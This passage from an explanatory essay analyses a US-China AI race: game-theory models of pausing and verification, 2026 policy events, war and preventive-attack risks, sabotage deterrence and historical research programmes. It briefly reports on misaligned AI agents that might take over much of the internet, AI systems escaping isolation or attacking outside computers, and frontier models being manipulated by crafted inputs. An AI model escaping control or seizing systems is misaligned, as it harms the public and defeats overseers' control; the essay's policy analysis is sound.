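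The fourth world, subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, but the follower races because racing is its only real chance of winning. It takes a greater fear of losing control to make the follower pause than to make the leader pause. American officials may find it natural to slow down when they are ahead, and be surprised when China doesn't find the same offer attractive.

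A "pause" in these formulas is milder than a moratorium, because one of the two pausing states still wins the prize, without any risk, and the model includes no penalty for delay. The model therefore fits slow, careful development better than a ban lasting many years. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends when one state wins, though they acknowledge that the loser might carry on and lose control of its own AI.

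They argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, so decision-makers' estimate of C is rising. They cite surveys, warnings from scientists, President Biden's 2023 executive order and the new government institutes for AI safety. One poll found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable. But public worry doesn't always change policy, and President Trump revoked Biden's order. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call for a ban, but that is no reason to doubt the algebra.

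### Racing despite shared ruin

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however severe, does nothing to deter a race if it would harm everyone.

Two states are close to deploying AGI. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment, D the cost of catastrophe to each state, and π the chance that the AI is safe. If the winner takes everything, the first state to deploy expects

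πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other expects

−(1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I, regardless of D.

Suppose that V is 10, I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 100. The state that deploys first expects to lose 13, but the one that comes second expects to lose 20. Each therefore hurries to deploy AI that makes both worse off. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe (a larger D) makes deployment unprofitable for a wider range of prizes but doesn't change the incentive to go first, so the region grows.

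The algebra is correct, but it compares going first only with letting the rival go first. In the example, a state that held back would get 0 if its rival held back too, which is better than losing 13 or 20. Tan leaves out mutual restraint because he assumes the race has already started and the rival will deploy. Abraham, Kavner and Moon examine the decision before a race begins, when each state can still choose restraint. Fudenberg and Koh allow for restraint even during the race, because rivals can see and respond to each other's moves.

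So the main disagreement is whether one side's restraint would lead the other to hold back. If the rival will deploy next week whatever happens, the shared danger does cancel out. But if it would wait another year in return for a matching promise, the danger is the best reason to make that promise. Tan's result is probably more relevant to the last weeks before deployment than to the years before it.

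Whether states slow down also depends on how much the loser gets. If the state that comes second receives a share S of the prize, the first state gains less by hurrying. In the example, S would have to be almost 49 per cent for states to wait as long as their joint interest requires. That is a lot to ask of a government that thinks it is winning. Tan's other remedy is to make anyone who deploys unsafe AI pay a penalty of twice D, which he acknowledges is impossible for a global catastrophe. A smaller penalty could still help with lesser disasters, but it would need a regulator that both states obey.

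### How long a deal could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) accepts that states face a prisoner's dilemma and asks whether inspections could sustain a deal. In his illustration, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances secretly and the other doesn't find out in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other finds out in time, both race and each gets 1.0.

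If the chance of discovery is p, cheating doesn't pay when

3.2 − 2.2p ≤ 2.5

or when p is at least 32 per cent. The inspectors don't need to be nearly perfect, but they do have to find the cheating before it succeeds. This gets harder over time.

In the main scenario, the leader is six months ahead. If it stopped, a follower that kept going would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it would gradually run out of things to copy. (Gan takes the 12-month assumption from AI Futures Project.) During the pause, both countries keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. The later a follower breaks the deal, the faster it catches up, even though the visible gap between the countries' models hasn't changed. This leaves inspectors less time, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive.

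| Months since the pause began | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the deal after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The deal stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If compute doubled every three months, the deal would last only 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost would prevent a deal from starting. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and could prove it, cooperation would be worth more to them and the deal could last 25.5 months.

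These dates aren't forecasts. Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the most important values, and the game assumes milder dangers than the rest of his scenario. With the scenario's own 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer cheating with a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so the threat of a race can't deter it from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, but the deal then lasts only until month 10.4. If a race carries only about a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the countries gain so little from the deal that it ends almost immediately. A deal enforced by the threat of racing seems to work only if a race is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding, but not so dangerous that nobody would carry out the threat.

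The direction of the main result is more believable than the dates. If a pause stops research but lets both countries build data centres, the speed at which each could cheat increases every month. Limiting the growth of compute would slow that increase, though it would also delay AI's benefits.

In Gan's simulations, the benefit of a mutual pause also depends heavily on what happens afterwards. A race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A 24-month mutual pause reduces that to 7 per cent if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country continues until it finishes its own AI, the chance is still 79 per cent. A pause followed by careless development in one country may therefore achieve very little.

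Domestic rules can backfire when the rival keeps racing. In the simulations, a limit on monthly risk reduces the danger from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the global danger from 80 to 97 per cent. The limit slows the leader most near the end, when its AI is strongest, and lets the follower catch up at a dangerous stage. Rules that spread the delay more evenly do better. This result supports opponents of unilateral limits, though it concerns large delays, not safety testing that takes a few days.

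### What happened in autumn 2026

The models disagree about whether fear can slow a race. The months after the Hugging Face incident gave them a partial test.

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of human extinction, will not stop the race. The Hugging Face incident had more effect than he predicted, since OpenAI held back some of its training. Some people in the industry wanted to slow down even before OpenAI paused. Fudenberg and Koh report that in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

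In September, Anthropic's chief executive joined them, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the incident had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might take over much of the internet.

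He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Today's models are much more useful to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to be swift to harbour and slow to berth.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
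2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. This looks like the middle row of the table for Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies would all prefer to pace themselves but none wants to go first. It could equally be a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone praises restraint and then cheats. We can't tell which from public statements, because a company could make them whether or not it intended to slow down. A better sign would be a company keeping a promise to go slower when it could safely break it.

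Some critics of the proposal feared that government intervention would mainly protect the largest companies from competitors. An agreement that only a few rich companies can afford to join could do that, and it would concentrate power over AI even if it made AI safer. An agreement could limit this harm by covering only the most powerful models and exempting smaller developers.

Trump wanted to keep America's lead, Chinese state media were suspicious of the proposal, and neither government offered to slow down if the other did. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that in late September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on that channel in talks with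 Chinese officials before the summit. The governments also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. They left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

Four days later, Trump gathered the heads of America's leading AI companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) emphasises that the accord is voluntary, though the text refers vaguely to future laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White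 House was considering making it binding.

Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions are fair. The accord could provide the transparency that Fudenberg and Koh recommend if the evaluators see unreleased models and can tell others what they find. But it sets no limit on the speed of development for the evaluators to enforce.

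The rewards for speed were also clear that week. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, described a path to a value of over $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI announced new products, and Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions. The delay might reduce pressure from investors, although OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

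In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written promise would be hard to verify, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds looks much like one who considers each carefully.

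That month Amodei (2026) also set out his position in more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He welcomes the incident channel with China, but wants America to keep export controls in place while it seeks cooperation.

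By the end of November, the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents, and American companies had accepted outside scrutiny in principle. No company or government had agreed to limit how fast it developed AI.

### Chip controls and the terms of a deal

Amodei's combination of export controls and cooperation is harder to judge than his supporters or his Chinese critics suggest. In Gan's model, a follower with less compute is easier to restrain. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At his main estimate of monitoring costs, no deal between such close rivals could start. America might therefore give inspectors more time by keeping China short of chips.

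But a country that expects to lose a race expects less from a deal that preserves its rival's lead. In Gan's main scenario, each country gets an equal share of control if they race. If the leader instead expects to win 55 per cent, and a deal would preserve that share, the deal lasts only 10.8 months. At 60 per cent, it lasts 2.9 months. The follower's thresholds for a moratorium rise similarly.

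So America may have to offer China something besides safety. It could share some of the benefits of AI, allow China more chips for uses that inspectors can check, or promise not to use its lead for coercion. Sharing the benefits fits best with the common good, because it could include other countries. More chips would make a deal more attractive but shorten the warning time, and a promise about coercion would be hard to enforce.

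People outside the two countries also need a say in the terms. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, written before the September essay, objects to Amodei's earlier proposals because they centre on a closed group of states, while a biological weapon or a loss of control would threaten everyone. The institute expects such a group to struggle with verification and legitimacy. A deal between Washington and Beijing would partly address verification because it would include the most important developers, but it wouldn't address legitimacy. Nigerians, for example, would be safer if the deal prevented a catastrophe, but they would also wait longer for new medicines under terms they had no say in.

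### What verification would need

Gan describes the inspections in a plan by the AI Futures Project, under which America and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its compute. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, developers would train models only in audited clusters, and research would be transparent. A five-year pause is far longer than any deal that lasts in his illustration, so the plan would need much cheaper monitoring or a bigger gain from cooperation.

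The first difficulty is counting the chips, because China's total is uncertain and smugglers have hidden some of them. Even an accurate count of the declared data centres would offer little reassurance if a large undeclared one existed. Chips that report their location could help, but older chips without that feature will be in use for years.

Inspectors also have to be quick. At the start of a two-year pause, a follower that cheats needs a year to catch up, so inspectors who detect it after ten months are in time. If the follower starts cheating 12 months into the pause, it needs only 8.6 months, and ten months is too slow. The leader also needs time to restart its own programme, and each month this takes shortens the deal by about four months in Gan's example. A treaty would therefore have to require faster detection as the pause went on, or set an earlier end date.

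Deterring cheating takes less monitoring than reliably catching it. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of discovery would make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, over three times what either country would be willing to pay for. Governments that fear losing everything may not accept a treaty that relies so heavily on the other side's good sense.

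Inspections can also reveal too much. Gan cites research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector checking that a data centre isn't training a frontier model may learn what it is doing instead, including military work. Gan's monitoring costs include only money and other resources, not this risk. The evaluators now entering American companies could test ways to check a model without exposing its secrets. But Beijing would probably not rely on evaluators chosen by American companies, and Washington would have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres if it wanted its own in China.

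Even good verification might fail near the end of the race. Tan expects verification to calm the early stages, when each country can see that the other is years from AGI. But once a follower sees that the leader is about to succeed, it may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. He recommends combining verification with a promise to share the prize, so that coming second is bearable.

The two governments could take some useful steps without inspectors in data centres. They could define which incidents they will report through their new channel, such as any case where an AI system escapes its isolation or attacks an outside computer. They could also exchange safety research that doesn't help anyone build more capable AI. Neither step would slow development, but the governments' willingness to slow down depends largely on evidence of the danger, and warnings about real incidents would give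 them better evidence.

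## How a race affects the risk of war

A race could end in catastrophe even if every AI system did what its owners wanted, because it could make war between America and China more likely. Many claims about this danger concern systems that nobody has built, but others have some support in the history of nuclear weapons. States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes, built systems to launch missiles automatically, and designed new weapons to get round a rival's defences. These cases show how governments behave when they feel threatened, but not whether AI will threaten them as much as nuclear weapons did.

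### How the security dilemma works

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and provoke them to respond. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, explains the idea in Perry World House's collection, drawing on Robert Jervis. A state that can't tell whether its rival's new weapons are for defence or attack will assume the worst and build more of its own. The rival then feels less safe and does the same. If one side expects to be weaker later, fighting now may even be rational. Kreps points to the period from 1945 to 1962, when America and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

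Suppose an American company trains a model that is much better than earlier ones at finding flaws in software. Americans may want it to protect their own banks and power stations, but it could also help them break into Chinese ones. Chinese officials can't tell which use the US government intends. They can't easily measure the threat either, because satellites can photograph missiles but not a model's abilities. Even people with full access to a model can disagree about how capable it is, as they did over how far DeepSeek V4 was behind the frontier.

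Rendall and colleagues argue that this uncertainty could lead two countries into a war that both expect to win. One of them might not know that it has already lost part of its defences to a cyberattack. James Fearon thinks hacking could also make war less likely, because a general who suspects that the enemy has hacked his systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, including an attack. Both effects are plausible, and nobody knows which would be larger.

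Each side may also fear a sudden shift in power. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a government may think it has only months before its rival gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might start a crash programme or put its forces on alert, and its rival would then have to respond. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also writes in Perry World House's collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. Fearon may be right that AGI couldn't disarm a nuclear power, but this will reassure China's leaders only if they believe it.

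### Faster armies and shorter crises

The idea of a race also encourages governments to put AI into their armed forces quickly. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued in a directive on military AI that "speed wins". Speed does help with some tasks, such as finding a target before it moves, but today's models have well-documented weaknesses. For example, Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that people can manipulate frontier models with cleverly designed inputs. Adopting such a model too early is more dangerous in an air-defence unit than in an office, because the unit may shoot down the wrong aircraft.

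Miles Brundage warns of a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. For example, one side's automated defences might misclassify a jamming signal as the start of an attack and disable the radar station that sent it. The other side's system might then classify the loss of its radar as an attack and fire back. The two systems could do serious damage before any officer understood what was happening, and a hotline between leaders would be too slow to help. Brundage accepts that procurement rules and officers' preference for human control will delay adoption, but he expects competition to make such caution seem too great a disadvantage.

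Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. Leaders choose to fight, even if they choose badly. He also thinks AI is unlikely, at least in the near term, to take control of large forces and start a war by itself. This is a good reason not to see a flash war as the most likely route to disaster. But people had time to make decisions in past crises, so the historical record is less reassuring about weapons that respond to each other in seconds.

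Shorter crises would be dangerous even if people still made every decision. Leaders would have to sort through large amounts of AI-generated information, some of it perhaps planted by an enemy, and might trust a machine's advice too much. AI might also give better advice than tired and frightened officials. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's suggestion that an AI built to assume its opponents are rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that the human officials avoided. There is little evidence yet for either possibility.

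A government that fears losing its leaders or communications at the start of a war may want a system that can launch a nuclear retaliation without them. The Soviet Union developed one, known as "dead hand". Rendall and colleagues expect such automation to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Several countries have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but that promise is harder to keep when a country feels insecure.

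Some defences against AI could also make accidents harder to stop. Fearon suggests that a country worried about hackers could program its missiles before launch and have no further contact with them, though he acknowledges that this would be dangerous.

### Attacking a rival's programme

A government that believes its rival is about to gain lasting dominance may attack the rival's AI programme first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this danger to argue against racing. They accept two assumptions behind the strongest case for a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. But if both assumptions are true, an American project threatens China and Russia just as a Chinese project would threaten America. China or Russia might then strike American data centres or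 chip factories, hoping that America, also wanting to avoid a nuclear war, would limit its response.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways a country might avoid this risk, and all of them have problems:

1. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then they aren't racing, and there is no need to race against them.
2. It might hide its progress. But a project this large uses a great deal of electricity, equipment and staff, which rivals can track.
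3. Its rivals might expect to win the race themselves. But then the race is very close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Better security stops spies from stealing the models and helping the rival keep up, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack. Putting everything in one well-guarded place gives the rival an easier target.

A rough calculation shows when an attack might look better than catching up. In the earlier example of China's response to American talk of a race, American dominance would cost China 100 units, and a crash programme costing 10 units would halve the chance of it. Suppose that a strike on American data centres would also halve that chance, but would lead to nuclear war with probability r, at a cost of 200 units. The strike is better than the crash programme only if

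200 × r < 10

or when r is below 5 per cent. But if America is so far ahead that a crash programme can't help, China has to compare the strike with doing nothing. If it puts the chance of American dominance at 80 per cent, the strike saves it 40 units and seems worthwhile for any r below 20 per cent.

A long lead gives the leader more time for safety testing, but a follower that can no longer catch up peacefully has much more reason to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let America reach AGI first, because it expects to put the technology to better use. It would then want to steal American models, and bombing the data centres would leave it with less to steal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war is most plausible when the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate its rivals.

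Rendall and colleagues take the threat of preventive war seriously but give several reasons to doubt it. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a programme. It is also hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a country would be especially likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

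There is little direct evidence either way. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI, in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting. But players in a war game know that the technology will work, and they lose nothing real by attacking. Real attacks on nuclear programmes are better evidence. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, so states will sabotage a technology they fear. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas America and China both do. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with America, so data centres are already targets in war, though not yet because of a race to AGI.

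American analysts openly discuss preventive attacks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, recommends an exercise to test when and how America might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and includes strikes on Chinese data centres among the options. The report also recommends talks with China, and describes its method as "informed speculation". Planning for an emergency is sensible, but Chinese officials can read these proposals too. They may respond by hiding their data centres, preparing to retaliate or developing AI faster, each of which would worry American officials.

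The country in the lead might also attack first, because once it had built AGI it could be tempted to use it before its rival caught up. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

Katzke and Futerman think these dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But this threshold is low only because racing alone is worth so little. If racing alone is worth 8, the threshold rises to one in three, and if it is worth more than 10, the countries are in a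 prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects to win without a war or a loss of control will therefore not find the argument convincing.

### Taiwan and its chips

Beijing claims Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. That dispute could cause a war even without an AI race, but Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. The more each government believes that compute will decide the future, the less willing it will be to let the other control the factories.

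Export controls may make this problem worse. Chinese companies that can buy chips made in Taiwan would lose a valuable supply if a war stopped production. If the controls block those purchases, China has less to lose from a war, while American companies still have a great deal to lose. This is a possible drawback of the controls, but probably not a decisive one, because China's claim to Taiwan is much older than its interest in AI and a war would be very damaging for many other reasons. Mueller adds that either side in a war over Taiwan might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or put pressure on its government, even if AI had not caused the war.

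### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* on the idea that nobody may attempt a bid for dominance if rivals can stop it. Schmidt and Wang had both helped spread the idea of a race, but here they and Hendrycks reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that satellites could easily detect such a project and that China would not wait for America to finish it.

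They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. They could do so in increasingly severe ways:

1. Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly sabotaging a project, for example by corrupting its training data.
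3. Openly launching cyberattacks on data centres or power plants.
4. Attacking those sites with missiles or other weapons.
5. Threatening targets unrelated to AI, or starting a wider war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this kind of deterrence already exists because data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. To keep sabotage from leading to war, they want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, build large data centres far from cities, and permit inspections. AI systems could carry out some inspections and report only whether a site was creating a dangerous new model. Hendrycks and his co-authors intend the standoff to be temporary and hope it will encourage states to agree on verification.

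Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack, which a state can hardly fail to notice. MAIM instead requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, so the state needs to know how close the rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard this is to observe. For instance, a better algorithm could greatly improve a model without changing how the data centre looks from above.

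IAPS expects China to be able to follow technical developments inside American AI projects. But it notes that many influential people in China doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. The Chinese government might therefore react too late even if its spies see every important development.

Another problem is deciding when to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that there is no obvious threshold, because each new model is usually only somewhat better than the last. A state that attacked after every improvement would be in constant conflict, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late. Governments could set a precise red line, such as a limit on training compute. But Mueller points out that an opponent could then safely go right up to the line, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further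 away.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks are more credible but may only cause delays. They may also stop working as AI companies improve their security, leaving a determined rival with only the more violent options.

Secret sabotage can also be hard to distinguish from an accident. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and his co-authors see as useful cover for saboteurs. But a country could then blame its rival for an accident, or fail to notice sabotage that was meant to deter it.

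AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal by replying that spy agencies and military hackers already prepare such operations routinely, so they need little persuading. This is fairly convincing for spying and minor sabotage. The article also argues that seeking dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. But each government will probably describe its own programme as defensive and its rival's as a bid for dominance.

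Stuxnet shows that sabotage is possible, but nobody has shown that the threat of it makes a country hold back. Iran continued to enrich uranium after Stuxnet.

### Whether speed could make war less likely

Kreps draws the opposite conclusion from the security dilemma. She argues that if uncertainty is the main danger, countries should get through the uncertain period quickly. She puts AGI 15 to 30 years away and expects its precursors sooner, so slow development could leave governments guessing about each other for a long time. Once AGI arrives, she thinks it could help keep the peace by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or what damage sanctions would do. Governments that ran similar simulations could agree on the likely consequences of their actions, even if they still wanted different things.

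Her argument works only if moving faster doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. If the risk of war is 1 per cent a year, ten uncertain years carry a total risk of about 10 per cent, and five carry about 5 per cent. But if moving twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, the total over five years is still about 10 per cent.

Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed, because her defense of racing assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, energy use and the amount of compute involved. She admits that a country may put itself at a disadvantage by revealing more than its rival. In a race for dominance, both sides would have strong reasons to hide their best work. They might remain uncertain about each other's progress even after one of them reaches AGI, since CNAS warns that its arrival may be neither sudden nor observable.

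Fearon gives a stronger reason to think that a race wouldn't end in a war between great powers. Before nuclear weapons, he says, such wars were like wrestling matches, in which size, strength and skill decided the result. Between nuclear powers, they are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. AI could greatly increase one country's military strength without giving it a way to win this kind of contest.

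He worries less about a planned nuclear first strike than about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. If AI weakened a country's ability to retaliate, he expects the country would find ways to restore it. American missile defences, for example, appear to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater. Such weapons preserve deterrence, but they are expensive and add to the dangers of an arms race.

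However, Fearon's argument doesn't support racing. If a nuclear power can safely come second, it has less reason to race as well as less reason to attack its rival's AI programme.

The fear that falling behind invites aggression is more reasonable for conventional wars. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If China put AI to effective military use years before America did, it might decide it could take Taiwan. But America can prevent that by building forces that work well against Chinese AI, without reaching AGI first or skipping safety tests. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that America make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its rivals' AI-enabled forces, whether or not it wins the race.

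Fearon also guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers in conventional wars, because attackers have to cross ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. He suggests that drones have already had this effect, so his guess has more evidence behind it than most predictions about AGI. If he is right, a country could fall somewhat behind in the race without becoming an easy target.

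Small changes in the risk of war would matter a great deal. If a race raised the risk of nuclear war from 0.5 to 1 per cent a year for eight years, it would add about 3.8 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. That is close to the 4.1-point limit in the base case of the break-even calculation. If falling behind raised the risk by the same amount instead, America would have a strong reason to keep up. But nobody can estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war to within half a percentage point, with or without AI.

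## Past national races that benefited the public

Rivalry between nations has sometimes produced things the whole world uses. The best-known examples are American research during the Second World War and the race to the Moon. But in both cases the government also spent enormous sums on research, and that money might have achieved much the same without a rival. Rivalry deserves credit only if it led to spending that would not otherwise have happened, or made the research more productive.

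### Wartime research

Before World War II, the US government funded very little research outside agriculture. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush and other scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to pay for research on weapons, and from 1941 Bush ran the effort through a new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The office signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Its contractors greatly advanced radar, developed new treatments for malaria and mass-produced penicillin.

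Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, examined what this spending did to later invention. They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT. For each cluster they calculated an OSRD rate, the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. They then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970, using an equation that in simplified form is

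ln(patents) = β_t × ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect

The cluster effect removes lasting differences between places and fields, and the year effect removes national changes from year to year. β_t then measures how far patenting in year t had pulled ahead in the clusters with higher OSRD rates. Before 1940 there was no such gap. By 1960, a cluster with twice the OSRD rate had about 20 per cent more patents, and by 1970 about 30 per cent. The most heavily funded clusters were then producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding. New companies had moved in or started up nearby, and neither the original contractors nor later government money accounts for the growth.

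OSRD didn't choose its projects at random, so it may have picked fields that were about to grow quickly anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that OSRD chose projects for their military use, and that the clusters had grown in parallel before the war. A harder problem is that an engineer who moves from Ohio to Massachusetts widens the gap between the two states without adding to the national total. So Gross and Sampat also compared countries, and found that in the most heavily funded fields, American patenting rose over 50 per cent more after the war than British and French patenting did. That suggests a real American gain, but some of it could be invention that would otherwise have happened in Europe.

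The study can't isolate rivalry at all, because every cluster was in the same country fighting the same war. It compares more money with less money. The case for rivalry comes from the history instead. Many American academics had distrusted government funding, and it took the war to change that. The war also encouraged allies to share. In September 1940 Britain gave the United States the cavity magnetron, the device that made compact, powerful radar possible, and after the war MIT's radar laboratory published its methods in 28 volumes that anyone could buy. (OSRD also helped to start work on the atomic bomb, so an overall verdict on its research depends on how one judges nuclear weapons.)

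### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Two months later, an American attempt to launch a satellite failed on live television. Congress responded in 1958 by creating NASA and passing the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The National Science Foundation's budget more than tripled in a year, from $40 million to $134 million.

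In 1961 President Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. In 2021 dollars, NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion that year to $51 billion in 1966, when it made up 4.4 per cent of federal spending. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion at the time, or roughly $250 billion in today's money.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union clearly led the United States to fund the Moon race. Kennedy told NASA's head in 1962 that beating the Russians was the reason to spend so much, and added, "I'm not that interested in space." After the 1969 landing, NASA's share of the federal budget fell, and from 1975 it was 1 per cent or less.

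Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tested whether space race spending made American manufacturing more productive. NASA sought out companies that were already good at the work, so comparing places with and without NASA contracts wouldn't have isolated the effect of the spending. Instead, the researchers used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out what a space programme needed. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties had already been working on that technology. They followed those industries from 1947 to 1992.

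Companies that received NASA money grew by 35 to 50 per cent, according to Kantor's *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025). But they did not become much more productive, and neighbouring industries gained almost nothing. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works.

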